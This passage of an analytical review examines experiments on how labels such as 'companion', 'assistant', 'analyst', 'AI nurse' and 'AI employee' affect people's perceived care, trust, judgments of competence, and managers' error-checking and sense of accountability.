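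An older experiment suggests the same thing, though. Kim, Merrill and Collins (2021), in *AI as a friend or assistant*, compared people's reactions to social AI, which keeps people company, with their reactions to functional AI, which helps with tasks. People had more positive attitudes to functional AI. Perceived usefulness explained the difference, since people considered functional AI more useful, and those who considered an AI more useful liked it better. They also found functional AI more realistic.

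Kim and colleagues measured general attitudes and perceived usefulness, not any of the three kinds of perceived care. Their result is compatible with the idea that "friend" makes AI seem warmer. But it suggests that warmth was not what most people wanted from AI in 2021, when few had talked to a machine that could hold a good conversation. Companion apps have since attracted many users, and the preference may be weaker now.

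Chen and colleagues' second study found no sign that people check a companion's output more carefully, though they might be expected to if they trust it less. Each participant answered eight obscure two-choice questions, reading a response of about 100 words from Theta before each choice. Two of Theta's responses were correct and consistent, two were correct but contradicted themselves, two were wrong but consistent, and two were wrong and contradictory. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. A consistent response said that they can and that divers explore the remains. A contradictory one also began with yes, but later mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

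Participants noticed the contradictions. They agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it was not. Those who had seen the machine film reacted more strongly, agreeing with the contradictory responses only 57% of the time. Their film had explained that a language model predicts one word after another, which may have made it easier to imagine that a fluent paragraph could be nonsense.

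So the machine film made people warier of bad reasoning, but the companion film did not make them measurably more gullible than people who had seen no film. The extra wariness had limited value in this quiz because half of the contradictory responses gave the correct answer, so someone who rejected them all would have been wrong half the time. A contradiction is presumably a better warning sign outside the quiz.

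A friendly manner can still make people readier to act on advice. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026) reports an experiment at a Chinese university in which 132 students received investment tips from a chatbot called Tobi. In each of seven rounds, they decided how many of 100 virtual coins to entrust to it. Half of the students had a version of Tobi that was presented as a friend, chatted casually and called them "friend". The others had a version that was presented as a servant, used formal language and called them "master". In both cases, a research assistant in a nearby room typed Tobi's messages from a script. The researchers made the investments fail in the fourth and sixth rounds.

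Students entrusted more coins to the friend, and their investments held up better after the losses. Mou and colleagues describe friendship as a buffer against the damage when trust is broken. That buffer also looks like a risk for users, because someone who keeps investing with an adviser that has lost their money may be relying on it too much. This experiment can't show whether the students were over-relying on the friend, since the researchers had fixed the losses and the students had no way to tell good advice from bad.

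This result conflicts with the other two less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues asked about trust in information, and Kim and colleagues compared a social AI with a useful one. Both versions of Tobi did the same useful job, so the friend was at no disadvantage in usefulness. The servant may also have put people off by calling its user "master". And the students experienced Tobi's whole manner of speaking over seven rounds, not just a label.

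### Feeling cared for

Researchers who study whether people feel cared for have to ask about the user's own state, such as whether they felt heard, comfortable or close. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2024)* compares an empathetic AI companion with an AI assistant that expresses no empathy, to test whether feeling heard explains a reduction in loneliness. This comparison tests how a chatbot behaves rather than what it is called, so an "assistant" with the same empathetic replies might reduce loneliness just as much.

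People can feel attached to an AI system that wasn't marketed as a companion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, recalls that when OpenAI tested a voice mode for GPT-4o, it noticed some users saying things to the model such as "This is our last day together." The voice and the conversation were evidently enough to create attachment without the "companion" label.

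Introducing a chatbot as a companion can make people less comfortable. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot on two consecutive days. To half of them it introduced itself as a "friendly companion" that would remember what they shared and get to know them, and to the rest as a "friendly stranger" that would forget everything. Each person had one conversation about harmless subjects such as music and cooking and one about loneliness and broken relationships, in random order. Both versions of the chatbot asked the same questions.

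The order of the topics mattered. When the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger (5.96 out of 7) than to the companion (5.20). When it began with hobbies, that difference disappeared. After the second conversation, people who had talked to the companion enjoyed it more than those who had talked to the stranger (5.70 against 4.77) and were keener to continue (5.24 against 4.27). One participant explained why the hobby questions were easy: "what risk could come from the world reading what book I like?"

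People may confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again, and in friends because they have come to trust them. A new acquaintance who claims to be a friend and immediately asks about their loneliness offers neither kind of safety. For a companion app, this would mean that the label works better once the user has some relationship with the app.

But Cox and colleagues changed more than the word "companion". The chatbot also said it would remember, described the benefits of remembering, and on the second day displayed the previous conversation above the new one. Any of this could have made people uneasy about privacy. Commercial companions usually do remember, so the result may well apply to them, but it can't be attributed to their label. The framing also didn't create much closeness, which averaged about 3 on a seven-point scale for the companion and 2.5 for the stranger.

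### Tests of the word alone

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that the designation "AI companion" itself frames a system as a social partner and may encourage people to treat it as human. This is plausible, but there is hardly any direct evidence for it. Even in 2025 and 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that gives people the same chatbot and changes only the word "companion", "friend" or "therapist". The studies that come closest all changed something else or something more:

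| Study | What differed between groups | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A film of up to five minutes | Belief in feelings and other mental capacities; trust in output |
| Banks and Li | A description of the companion's mind | Belief in feelings; potential as a companion |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | A statement about motives | Belief in good intentions; feeling of connection |
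| Kim and colleagues | The type of AI, social or functional | Attitudes and usefulness, but no kind of care |
| Mou and colleagues | Manner of speaking and forms of address | Trust in an adviser, which is close to belief in good intentions |
| Cox and colleagues | "Companion" or "stranger", and what the chatbot would remember | Comfort and closeness, which are close to feeling cared for |

Experiments that hold the chatbot constant and change its label mostly compare "human" with "AI". *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes one by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues. Each of the 22 participants talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam, found that conversation more comforting and credited Sam with more capacity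 to feel and act, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

The three kinds of perceived care changed differently in this study. Belief in feelings and the sense of comfort were both higher for Sam, but participants did not find Sam significantly more trustworthy, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. With 22 participants, these differences are only tentative evidence. Still, if people respond to a human name without believing that it belongs to a human, they might also respond to "friend" while knowing that they are talking to a program.

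Larger experiments on the same contrast have had conflicting results. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reviews one in which every participant received sympathetic replies written by AI, some labelled as AI and some as human. People rated the human-labelled replies as more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that AI had edited them. *Beyond the Assigned Label* reports that an AI label had no effect on perceived empathy or satisfaction in an experiment where 187 people used a mental-health chatbot with or without the label.

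Neither result can replace a direct test of "companion" against "assistant". A human label changes whether people think they are talking to someone who can care. People choosing between a companion and an assistant know that both are software, so the difference between those labels is likely to be smaller.

A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same model with the same instructions, but introduce it in the opening line as a "companion" to some people and an "assistant" to others. They would then ask separate questions about the program's feelings, its intentions and the user's own sense of being cared for, because a single question about whether the chatbot is "caring" would mix all three.

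## Competence: what "AI", job titles and "expert" suggest

A name can make a system sound capable as well as caring. Companies can imply ability by calling a product "AI", giving it a job title such as "analyst", or presenting it as a specialist. Researchers have tested all three, but they have mostly asked people what they think of a system and much less often checked what people do with its answers.

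### Changing a single term

In the first of their two studies, Langer and colleagues asked people, most of them British, to rate one of ten terms on five-point scales, without telling them what the system was for. The scales covered how easily people could picture the system and how complex, controllable, familiar, humanlike and competent it seemed.

The choice of term affected all six ratings. It explained 44% of the variation in familiarity and 36% of the variation in how easily people could picture what the term described, which is unsurprising, since the terms ranged from "computer" to "sophisticated statistical model". It explained less of the variation in competence (18%), controllability and humanlikeness (14% each) and complexity (11%).

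"Artificial intelligence" seemed the most humanlike of the ten terms (2.39) and "computer" the least (1.65). But "artificial intelligence" did not stand out for competence. It scored 4.01, and "computer" (4.23) and "computer program" (4.10) did at least as well. The lowest scores went to "decision support system" (3.45) and "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44), more than a standard deviation below "artificial intelligence". The questionnaire may have favoured general terms such as "computer" over terms that suggest a single use, such as "decision support system", because its questions covered whether the thing could adapt to changing situations and whether people could use it flexibly for various tasks.

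The same participants then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, average ratings for the other nine terms were all within 0.14 points of those for "artificial intelligence", whereas the choice of task moved ratings by up to 1.84 points. The study could rule out a half-point effect of the term, but not a quarter-point one. Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison with a human led people to treat every term as "not a human". A specific task may also give people more to base their judgment on than a name does.

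For their second study, Langer and colleagues repeated part of a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, whose participants had read about decisions made by an "algorithm" or a human manager. In one version of the story, the system uses data on past breakdowns to assign a worker called Chris a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Langer and colleagues kept Lee's text but varied the word for the decision-maker. The table shows the resulting trust ratings beside the competence ratings from the first study.

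| Term | Competence in general (out of 5) | Trust to evaluate Chris (out of 7) | Trust to assign his work (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | – | 4.61 | 5.38 |

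The "sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted system for evaluating Chris and the least trusted for assigning his work. Terms that sounded more competent in general tended to get more trust for assigning work, but the order almost reversed for evaluating a person. With only six terms and different participants in the two studies, this pattern is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that terms suggesting ability also produce trust. The statistical model also had an advantage, because it was the only one of the six terms with a flattering adjective.

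Ratings of fairness followed a similar pattern, ranging from 3.00 for "artificial intelligence" to 4.05 for the statistical model when the system evaluated Chris, but only from 5.56 to 5.91 when it assigned his work. Langer and colleagues suspect that people pay more attention to the name when the idea of a machine doing the job already bothers them. A longer questionnaire on procedural justice, with seven questions on topics such as bias and the chance to appeal, found no differences between terms. Trust and fairness had only one question each, and the effect of a term may average out over several questions.

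### Comparing studies that used different words

These results make it harder to compare studies that use different terms. When the task was evaluating Chris, people trusted the human manager 2.13 points more than "artificial intelligence" but only 0.94 points more than the "sophisticated statistical model". Two otherwise identical experiments using those terms would both show that people trust the human more, but the gap would be more than twice as large in the one that used "artificial intelligence".

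A reader cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount for each word, because a word's effect depends on the task. Langer and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Lee found that people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and colleagues found that people preferred an "AI technology" to humans for university admissions. These results don't show that "AI" sounds better than "algorithm", because the studies also differed in setting and participants, and the word may have had little to do with the different results. In Langer and colleagues' own experiment, people trusted the "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" to evaluate Chris.

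Langer and colleagues' strongest claim is that whether a study replicates could depend on the word it uses for the system. Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. The new experiment found the same when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four terms, people trusted it significantly less than the manager.

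However, "algorithm", the word Lee used, was one of those four, so something other than the word must explain at least part of the failure to replicate, perhaps the participants or chance. The difference between "robot" and "artificial intelligence" is also well within the range of chance, even though only "artificial intelligence" scored significantly lower than the manager (by 0.44 points, compared with 0.24 for "robot").

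The terms probably had close to their strongest effect in these experiments, because participants knew almost nothing else about the system and the researchers excluded those who couldn't recall which term they had read. Langer and colleagues expect that concrete information, such as 95% accuracy in testing, would weaken the effect, but they did not test this.

### Job titles

Chatbots that do nearly the same work can have titles of very different rank. Wysa and JoBot offer similar psychological exercises, but Wysa is billed as a "coach" and JoBot as a "psychologist" (Yanit, 2025, *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?*). Many companies choose "assistant", expecting people to think of a helper and be more willing to use the product, though earlier research suggested that this is a mistake. In a 2022 study by Jeon that Yanit cites, customers of a sportswear shop found a chatbot more knowledgeable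 and likeable when its title was "manager" instead of "representative", and were more willing to buy what it recommended.

Yanit suspected the best title depends on how critical the task is, meaning how personal it is and how much harm a failure could do. In a preliminary study, 313 people rated how critical four tasks were. Then 309 people read about a home assistant called Peanut.ai and rated its status and their willingness to use it. Those who rated its status higher were more willing to use it, but everyone read the same description, so this study can't show that a title caused the difference.

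Three experiments, with about 300 people each, changed only the job title in the description of an AI system. "Nina" was a task assistant or a task manager, "PAI" was a teaching assistant or a teacher, and "Orchid", which helps people improve their credit scores, was a credit assistant or a credit analyst.

| Task | How critical (out of 7) | Willingness to use the "assistant" (out of 7) | Willingness to use the other title (out of 7) |
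|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 4.54 | 5.14 | 5.46 (manager) |
| Tutoring | 4.98 | 5.22 | 5.54 (teacher) |
| Improving a credit score | 5.44 | 5.02 | 4.63 (analyst) |

People preferred the higher title for the first two tasks and the assistant for the third. The differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and each was barely statistically significant, so they need replication.

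Yanit attributes the preferences to perceived humanlikeness, measured partly by asking whether the AI can think, understand feelings and tell right from wrong. In this account, people associate expertise and independent action with humans, so a higher title makes a chatbot seem more human and therefore more competent, which makes people more willing to use it. In the experiment with Nina, "manager" raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.46 points. Each point of humanlikeness was associated with 0.40 points of competence, and each point of competence with 0.43 points of willingness. Multiplying the three gives 0.08 points of willingness, about a quarter of the 0.32-point difference between the titles. The rest came through other routes, such as perceived warmth, or is too uncertain to assign.

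Yanit tested only the first step in that chain experimentally, by changing the title. The same questionnaire measured humanlikeness, competence and willingness, and someone who likes the look of a product may rate it higher on all three. Langer and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether people need to see a machine as humanlike to consider it competent, since "computer" scored lowest of the ten terms on humanlikeness and highest on competence. Yanit limits the claim to conversational AI, where humanlike qualities may well matter more.

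The pattern reversed for the credit task, where the title "analyst" lowered perceived humanlikeness by 0.34 points. Yanit proposes that people who face a critical task feel vulnerable, look for an ally, and protect their own standing by seeing a high-status machine as less human, but the experiment did not measure vulnerability or the wish for an ally. Participants also thought the analyst was riskier to use, by 0.31 points, which made them less willing to use it whether or not they saw it as humanlike.

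A simpler explanation for the reversal may be that a credit analyst usually works for the lender and decides whether a borrower is a bad risk, while a credit assistant sounds like someone on the borrower's side. If that is why people preferred the assistant, the result has more to do with the phrase "credit analyst" than with how critical the task is. The other numbers fit this explanation at least as well. The credit task scored less than half a point higher for criticality than tutoring, which seems a small difference to reverse a preference. People also rated the analyst only slightly higher in status than the assistant (4.05 against 3.65), but rated the manager well above the task assistant (4.39 against 2.95).

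To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same pair of titles on an unimportant task and an important one. Yanit did not do this, and acknowledges that the studies can't statistically compare levels of criticality. Until someone runs that test, Yanit's advice to companies, such as calling a mental-health chatbot a "psychiatry assistant" instead of a "psychiatrist", remains a guess.

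### From specialist televisions to the "AI nurse"

Calling a machine a specialist can change how people judge its output, even when the output is the same. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's *The Media Equation* describes an experiment from the early 1990s in which they and Glenn Leshner showed people the same news and entertainment segments on televisions with different signs. Some participants watched everything on a "news and entertainment television". Others watched the news on a "news television" and the entertainment on an "entertainment television". The second group found the news more informative and objective, and the entertainment more relaxing and enjoyable.

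A television doesn't write the news, so the sign was no evidence about the programmes. According to Stanford University News Service, the researchers thought people were applying a rule from social life, that a jack of all trades is master of none. But the participants also found the news "newsier" on the news set. The word "news" on the sign could have made them notice whatever is most typical of news, without their crediting the television with any expertise.

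Yanit lists several later studies, up to 2017, in which people saw specialist computer systems and media agents as more competent than generalist ones. With AI, rating a "medical" chatbot higher can be sensible, because a chatbot trained on medical records might know more medicine.

A large recent experiment nevertheless found no overall advantage for a specialist. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 American adults read three conversations in which someone asks for health advice, about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to an emergency room with chest discomfort, or freezing one's eggs. The adviser was a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general system not built for clinical use.

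| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (out of 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The person should follow it (out of 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the adviser (out of 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

On the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort (the first two rows), the AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT on any of the three measures, and both did worse than the human. So calling the AI a nurse did not give it the credibility of a human nurse, and claiming that it had medical training did not help either.

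ChatGPT's fame may have hidden an effect of specialization, since the comparison was between an unknown specialist and the best-known brand in the field. A fairer test would use two unknown chatbots, one general and one medical. Landrum and colleagues add that people may already think of general-purpose chatbots as competent in most subjects. If so, people may be becoming less likely to assume that a general-purpose machine is less competent than a specialized one. Langer and colleagues' competence ratings, in which the all-purpose "computer" came first, are compatible with that.

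The specialist label did appeal to participants who were more sceptical of medicine, for instance because they believed they understood their health better than most doctors do. They rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but scepticism did not correlate significantly with how competent participants found ChatGPT or the human nurse. Landrum and colleagues suggest that an AI nurse offers sceptical people medical knowledge without the medical establishment. The correlation is weak and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it raises the possibility that a title such as "AI nurse" attracts the people least likely to check its advice with a doctor.

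### Perceived ability and acceptance of wrong answers

A higher competence rating doesn't necessarily mean that people will accept more wrong answers. In a simple model, a question has two possible answers, and the user and the system disagree. The user thinks she is right with probability *p* and the system is right with probability *a*. If she treats these as independent, she should switch only when *a* is greater than *p*.

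Now suppose that an impressive title raises *a*, the accuracy a user expects of the system, from 70% to 80%. A user who is 55% sure of her own answer switches to the system's under either title, and one who is 90% sure keeps her own. The title only changes the decisions of users who are between 70% and 80% sure. They accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so the impressive title improves their decisions if the system really is right 80% of the time. Whether it causes overreliance depends on how accurate the system is and how well users can judge their own answers.

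None of the experiments in this section measured overreliance. Langer and colleagues collected only ratings, and note that they can say little about behaviour. Yanit's participants saw a description of the AI, sometimes with a picture, but never used it. The television viewers judged programmes, and those judgements have no right answer. Landrum and colleagues came closest by asking whether the person in the story should follow the advice, but all of the medical advice about cholesterol and chest discomfort was accurate, so following it would not have been overreliance.

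The experiment also provides some evidence about the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Half of the participants read advice that was correct but surprising, for example that a person with chest discomfort should treat it as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. People found surprising advice less credible than expected advice (3.12 against 3.46), and the gap was larger for chest discomfort than for cholesterol. The gap did not differ detectably between the licensed human nurse, the AI labelled as a nurse and ChatGPT.

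The document review by Wiles and colleagues and the quiz by Chen and colleagues are the relevant studies on wrong answers. In the quiz, the films made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the model.

### Do modest words make people careful?

Even if impressive names can make people trust a system too much, the evidence that modest names such as "assistant" or "tool" keep them careful is poor. This is partly because "careful" can mean either being reluctant to adopt a product or checking its answers after adopting it.

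In Yanit's experiments, the title "assistant" made people slightly less willing to use an AI for office tasks and tutoring. But for the credit task, the most critical of the three, it made them more willing and made the AI seem less risky. If that result holds up, the modest title makes people less cautious in the kind of task where they have most to lose. These results concern reluctance to use an AI, and no experiment in the series tested whether someone who hesitates to try an "assistant" might trust it completely a week later.

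It isn't clear which words are modest. Langer and colleagues' participants considered a "computer program" just as competent as "artificial intelligence", though the term sounds humbler, and they trusted it to assign work almost as much as they trusted a human manager. The best evidence on "tool" comes from Chen and colleagues, who found higher trust after their tool film. The film did much more than use the word, but the result doesn't support the idea that "tool" makes people wary.

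The design of a product can also suggest a role, whatever the label. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, asked 345 business students to choose from the same set of headphones using an ordinary page of search results, an AI-written summary or a simulated conversation with a chatbot. Afterwards, the students ticked every role they thought the system played, and the researchers sorted them into three groups based on their answers. The group that saw the system as an advisor included 17% of the students who used the ordinary search page and 31% of those who used the chatbot.

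All 81 students in that group had also ticked "assistant", so they saw the word as compatible with a system that gives advice and that people might defer to. A company that calls its chatbot an assistant therefore can't assume that users will treat its answers as drafts to check.

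## Accountability: what "agent", "teammate" and "employee" suggest

A job title such as "analyst" suggests ability. "Employee", "teammate" and "agent" also suggest that someone other than the user did the work and might be accountable for its mistakes. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles of Boston University compares AI to a spreadsheet. She says people who find an error in their own spreadsheet think they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve made the error.

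An accountability shift occurs when perceived responsibility moves from a person or company to the AI system. This can happen without changing who is legally liable or who loses their job over an error.

### No effect on the average manager

The most direct evidence comes from the document-review experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Managers read that the same flawed drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Managers in human resources checked job descriptions, and managers in finance checked budgets. Of the 1,261 who answered an initial survey, 857 came back about a week later for the experiment, and 813 of those passed an attention check. About two thirds were directors, vice presidents or executives.

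The main measure of how well managers checked for errors was the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of errors that a manager caught, and precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are errors. Precision is 70%, recall is 35%, and F1 is 0.47. The manager could not get a high F1 by flagging everything, because precision would be very low, or by flagging only one obvious error, because recall would be very low.

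Across all managers, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes:

| All managers | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Paid a price to request another reviewer | 46% | 48% | 45% |
| Responsibility given to oneself (out of 100) | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 14 | 17 | 0 |
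| Responsibility given to one's team | 21 | 19 | 33 |

The label is unlikely to have had a large average effect on checking, because the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 0.04 drop in F1 to a 0.03 rise. The managers had also noticed the label. About 89% of the AI-employee group could say afterwards who had drafted the documents, compared with 76% of the tool group. The three extra points of responsibility assigned to the AI system fell just short of statistical significance.

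Managers kept well over half of the responsibility for themselves, whether a human or an AI had written the drafts. When the drafter was human, they gave most of the rest to their team, presumably because Alex belonged to it. They did not treat ALEX-3 as a team member in this way. Managers were also more willing to let a human assistant make at least some decisions alone: 66% of those who had reviewed a human's work would allow it, compared with 48% for the AI employee and 43% for the tool.

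### Firms that list AI on the chart

In the initial survey, 23% of managers said their company lists AI agents on its organizational chart or on a chart of who handles which work. Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an imaginary finance department whose AI employee, Heath Ledger, has a job description and monthly performance reviews. The AI matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and schedules routine payments, but a human manager has to sign off before any money leaves the company.

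Among managers at firms with AI on the chart, the label did make a difference:

| Managers with AI on the chart | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Paid a price to request another reviewer | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility given to oneself (out of 100) | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 19 | 27 | 0 |

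Calling the drafter an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool" lowered the F1 score by 7 points (about 16%) and raised requests for another reviewer by 22 points (about 44%). Managers also assigned about 9 points less responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

In the other firms, the AI-employee label raised F1 by 1.5 points, which is well within the range of chance. Weighting the two results by group size gives 0.77 × 1.5 − 0.23 × 6.9, or −0.4 points, so a sizeable effect in a minority of firms nearly disappears from the average.

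The 16% refers to the F1 score, while the number of errors caught fell by 19%. In a set of documents with 100 errors, the label would have reduced the number these managers caught from 37 to 30. They had only twenty minutes to check five documents, and might have caught more under either label with more time.

The pattern did not appear with the human employee, so delegating to a subordinate doesn't explain it by itself. It is less certain that managers check a human's work more carefully than a tool's. If 23% of the participants in the experiment also had AI on the chart, each of the three groups had only about 60 such managers, and a five-point difference could easily be chance.

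### Why the chart might matter

Wiles and colleagues think the label affects managers only where their organization has made it credible. A manager whose firm has no AI employees sees ALEX-3 as software with a job title in a fictional scenario, while one who already works alongside such a system recognizes it as a member of staff with its own duties and may attribute its errors to the system itself.

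Interviews suggest that some managers do talk as if an AI agent were responsible for its mistakes. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass says that one manager, whose company has an agent named Kevin, told the researchers that the response to an error is "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Another told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would dock the AI's bonus, but that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." An employee who makes mistakes may be retrained, warned or fired. None of these measures holds an AI system to account, so when managers assign responsibility to one, nobody may be held accountable.

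If the effect depends on credibility, it should spread as more companies put AI on their organization charts, and the average result from January 2026 will soon be out of date. But the effect may not spread if these companies or their managers were different to begin with.

The two groups differed in firm size and rank. Of the managers with AI on the chart, 31% worked at firms with more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of the others, and 43% ranked below director, compared with 30%. Wiles and colleagues tested daily use of AI, working in the technology industry and working at a large firm as explanations, and none of these accounted for the pattern. They did not report the same check for rank, one of the bigger differences between the groups. Managers may also have brought habits from work, such as asking for a second reviewer because company procedure already requires one for an AI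 agent's output.

The wording of the story could also explain the result. The tool group read "you used an AI tool" to draft the documents, while the other groups read that ALEX-3 or Alex had drafted them. The manager was therefore the author in the first version and the supervisor in the others. Managers might feel just as little responsibility for drafts that a colleague produced with an AI tool, or just as much for drafts that they themselves told an AI employee to write. The experiment tested neither case, so it can't separate the effect of "employee" from the effect of who started the work.

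Another reason for caution is that splitting the managers by org chart was not the primary analysis that Wiles and colleagues registered in advance. The public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes but doesn't mention org charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Testing more subgroups makes a chance finding more likely. With four independent splits and no real effect, the probability of at least one result significant at the 5% level is about 19% for each outcome (1 − 0.95⁴).

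Wiles and colleagues reported four splits, three of them as checks. Based on the published estimates and standard errors, the difference between the two kinds of firm has a p-value of about 0.004 for review requests and 0.03 for the F1 score. Only the difference in review requests would remain significant after a standard correction for four splits, though that correction may be too strict for checks that the researchers ran to challenge their own result. For the two shifts in responsibility, the p-values are about 0.06 and 0.08. The evidence that managers at these firms ask for more review is therefore stronger than the evidence that they check less carefully or feel less responsible.

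### Passing the work on

In a later version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues describe a "hot potato" effect, named after the children's game in which players try not to get stuck with an object. A second review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the manager's blame if something goes wrong. HCAMag quotes Wiles describing the attitude she sees behind the effect as "it's already not my job."

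The extra requests could also reflect good judgment. Nearly every manager requested another review when there was no penalty for doing so, so the researchers added one. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The typical manager caught well under half, so requesting a review was usually the right choice.

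Wiles and colleagues also scored whether managers asked for review after doing badly and declined it after doing well. In firms with AI on the chart, the AI-employee label raised this score by about 17 points. These managers did a worse job but were more likely to get help with it. They weren't detectably less confident about signing off, however, so it is unclear whether they knew how badly they had done.

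Whether the final documents would be worse depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. Suppose that person catches 37% of the errors that remain, as the managers in the tool group did, and that requests have nothing to do with how well the first manager performed. Out of 100 errors, the two stages would catch:

- AI tool: 37 + 0.50 × 63 × 0.37 = 48.7
- AI employee: 30 + 0.72 × 70 × 0.37 = 48.6

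The quality is the same, but 100 managers now need 72 second reviews instead of 50. If the second reviewer also thinks of the drafter as an AI employee and catches only 30%, the second total drops to 45.1. Under the first assumption, the label mostly takes up colleagues' time. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of the researchers, describes this extra work to Rogelberg (2026) as "churn and excess overhead in the organization".

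### The headline figure

The reported drop in error detection varies between accounts of the study. It is 16% in both the March 2026 draft and HCAMag's report on the version published in July, which had a new subtitle, "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". By November the subtitle was "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability" and the figure was 17%, though the other main figures had not changed. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes a Harvard Business Review article by members of the team, gives 18%.

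BCG attributes the 18% to "a study of more than 1,200 managers" but doesn't mention that the effect was confined to firms with AI on the chart. This omission matters more than the small differences above. The summary also gives shifts in responsibility of 9 and 8 points, which match the subgroup. Among all managers, the shifts were 1.5 and 3 points, and the F1 score fell by less than 1%. More than 1,200 people took the survey, but BCG's figures come from comparing two groups of about 60.

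Rogelberg likewise attributes the subgroup's results to everyone who read about an AI employee. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports the results correctly. It explains that the stated source made little difference in general, but that managers at firms with AI on the organizational chart caught substantially fewer mistakes.

The press has also reported effects on morale. Rogelberg writes that participants assigned an AI employee were 7% more concerned about being replaced and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use AI. In the March draft, the label did not affect worries about job security, which about 21% of managers had under either label. The draft does report a correlation in the initial survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the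 company would use AI. The press figures may come from that survey. In a summary of their article, however, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also list eroded trust and professional identity among the findings of the randomized experiment.

They add that treating AI as an employee does not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it, which removes one of the reasons companies give for doing so. The experiment supports this only weakly, because 89% of the managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools and 94% wanted to learn about them, which left few of them to persuade. A sample of reluctant workers would be a better test.

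### Teammates

"Teammate" suggests an equal with its own responsibilities, while "employee" suggests a subordinate. ALEX-3 reported to the manager, and checking a subordinate's work is part of a manager's job. According to The Star, one manager described the company's agent, Scout, to the researchers as "technically an equivalent peer on your team". People might check an equal's work less than a subordinate's, in which case "teammate" would weaken oversight more than "employee" does, but Wiles and colleagues did not test the two words against each other.

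People can also see an AI system as a teammate when no one has called it one. Harris-Watson and colleagues found, in a June 2026 article in the journal *Human Factors*, that perceiving AI as a teammate has different effects from presenting it as one.

In a survey by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more optimistic about it, keener to adopt it and more worried about their jobs. When the researchers assigned the label at random, none of these attitudes changed. Companies may call AI a teammate because they are already enthusiastic about it, and people may see it as one because it already works well for them. A correlation between seeing AI as a teammate and working well with it therefore doesn't show that a company can get the same benefit by changing the label.

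In another experiment, people trusted a language model more when the researchers presented it as a teammate rather than a tool. This seems to conflict with the finding of no average effect on managers, and with the study by Chen and colleagues, in which people trusted language models more after watching a film that presented them as tools.

The results may be more consistent than they look. Wiles and colleagues counted errors, and people can report more trust without changing what they do. The word "tool" also came with practical tips in Chen and colleagues' film but not in the managers' story. And people who review budgets for a living have a routine, which a label may not change as easily as it changes a questionnaire rating.

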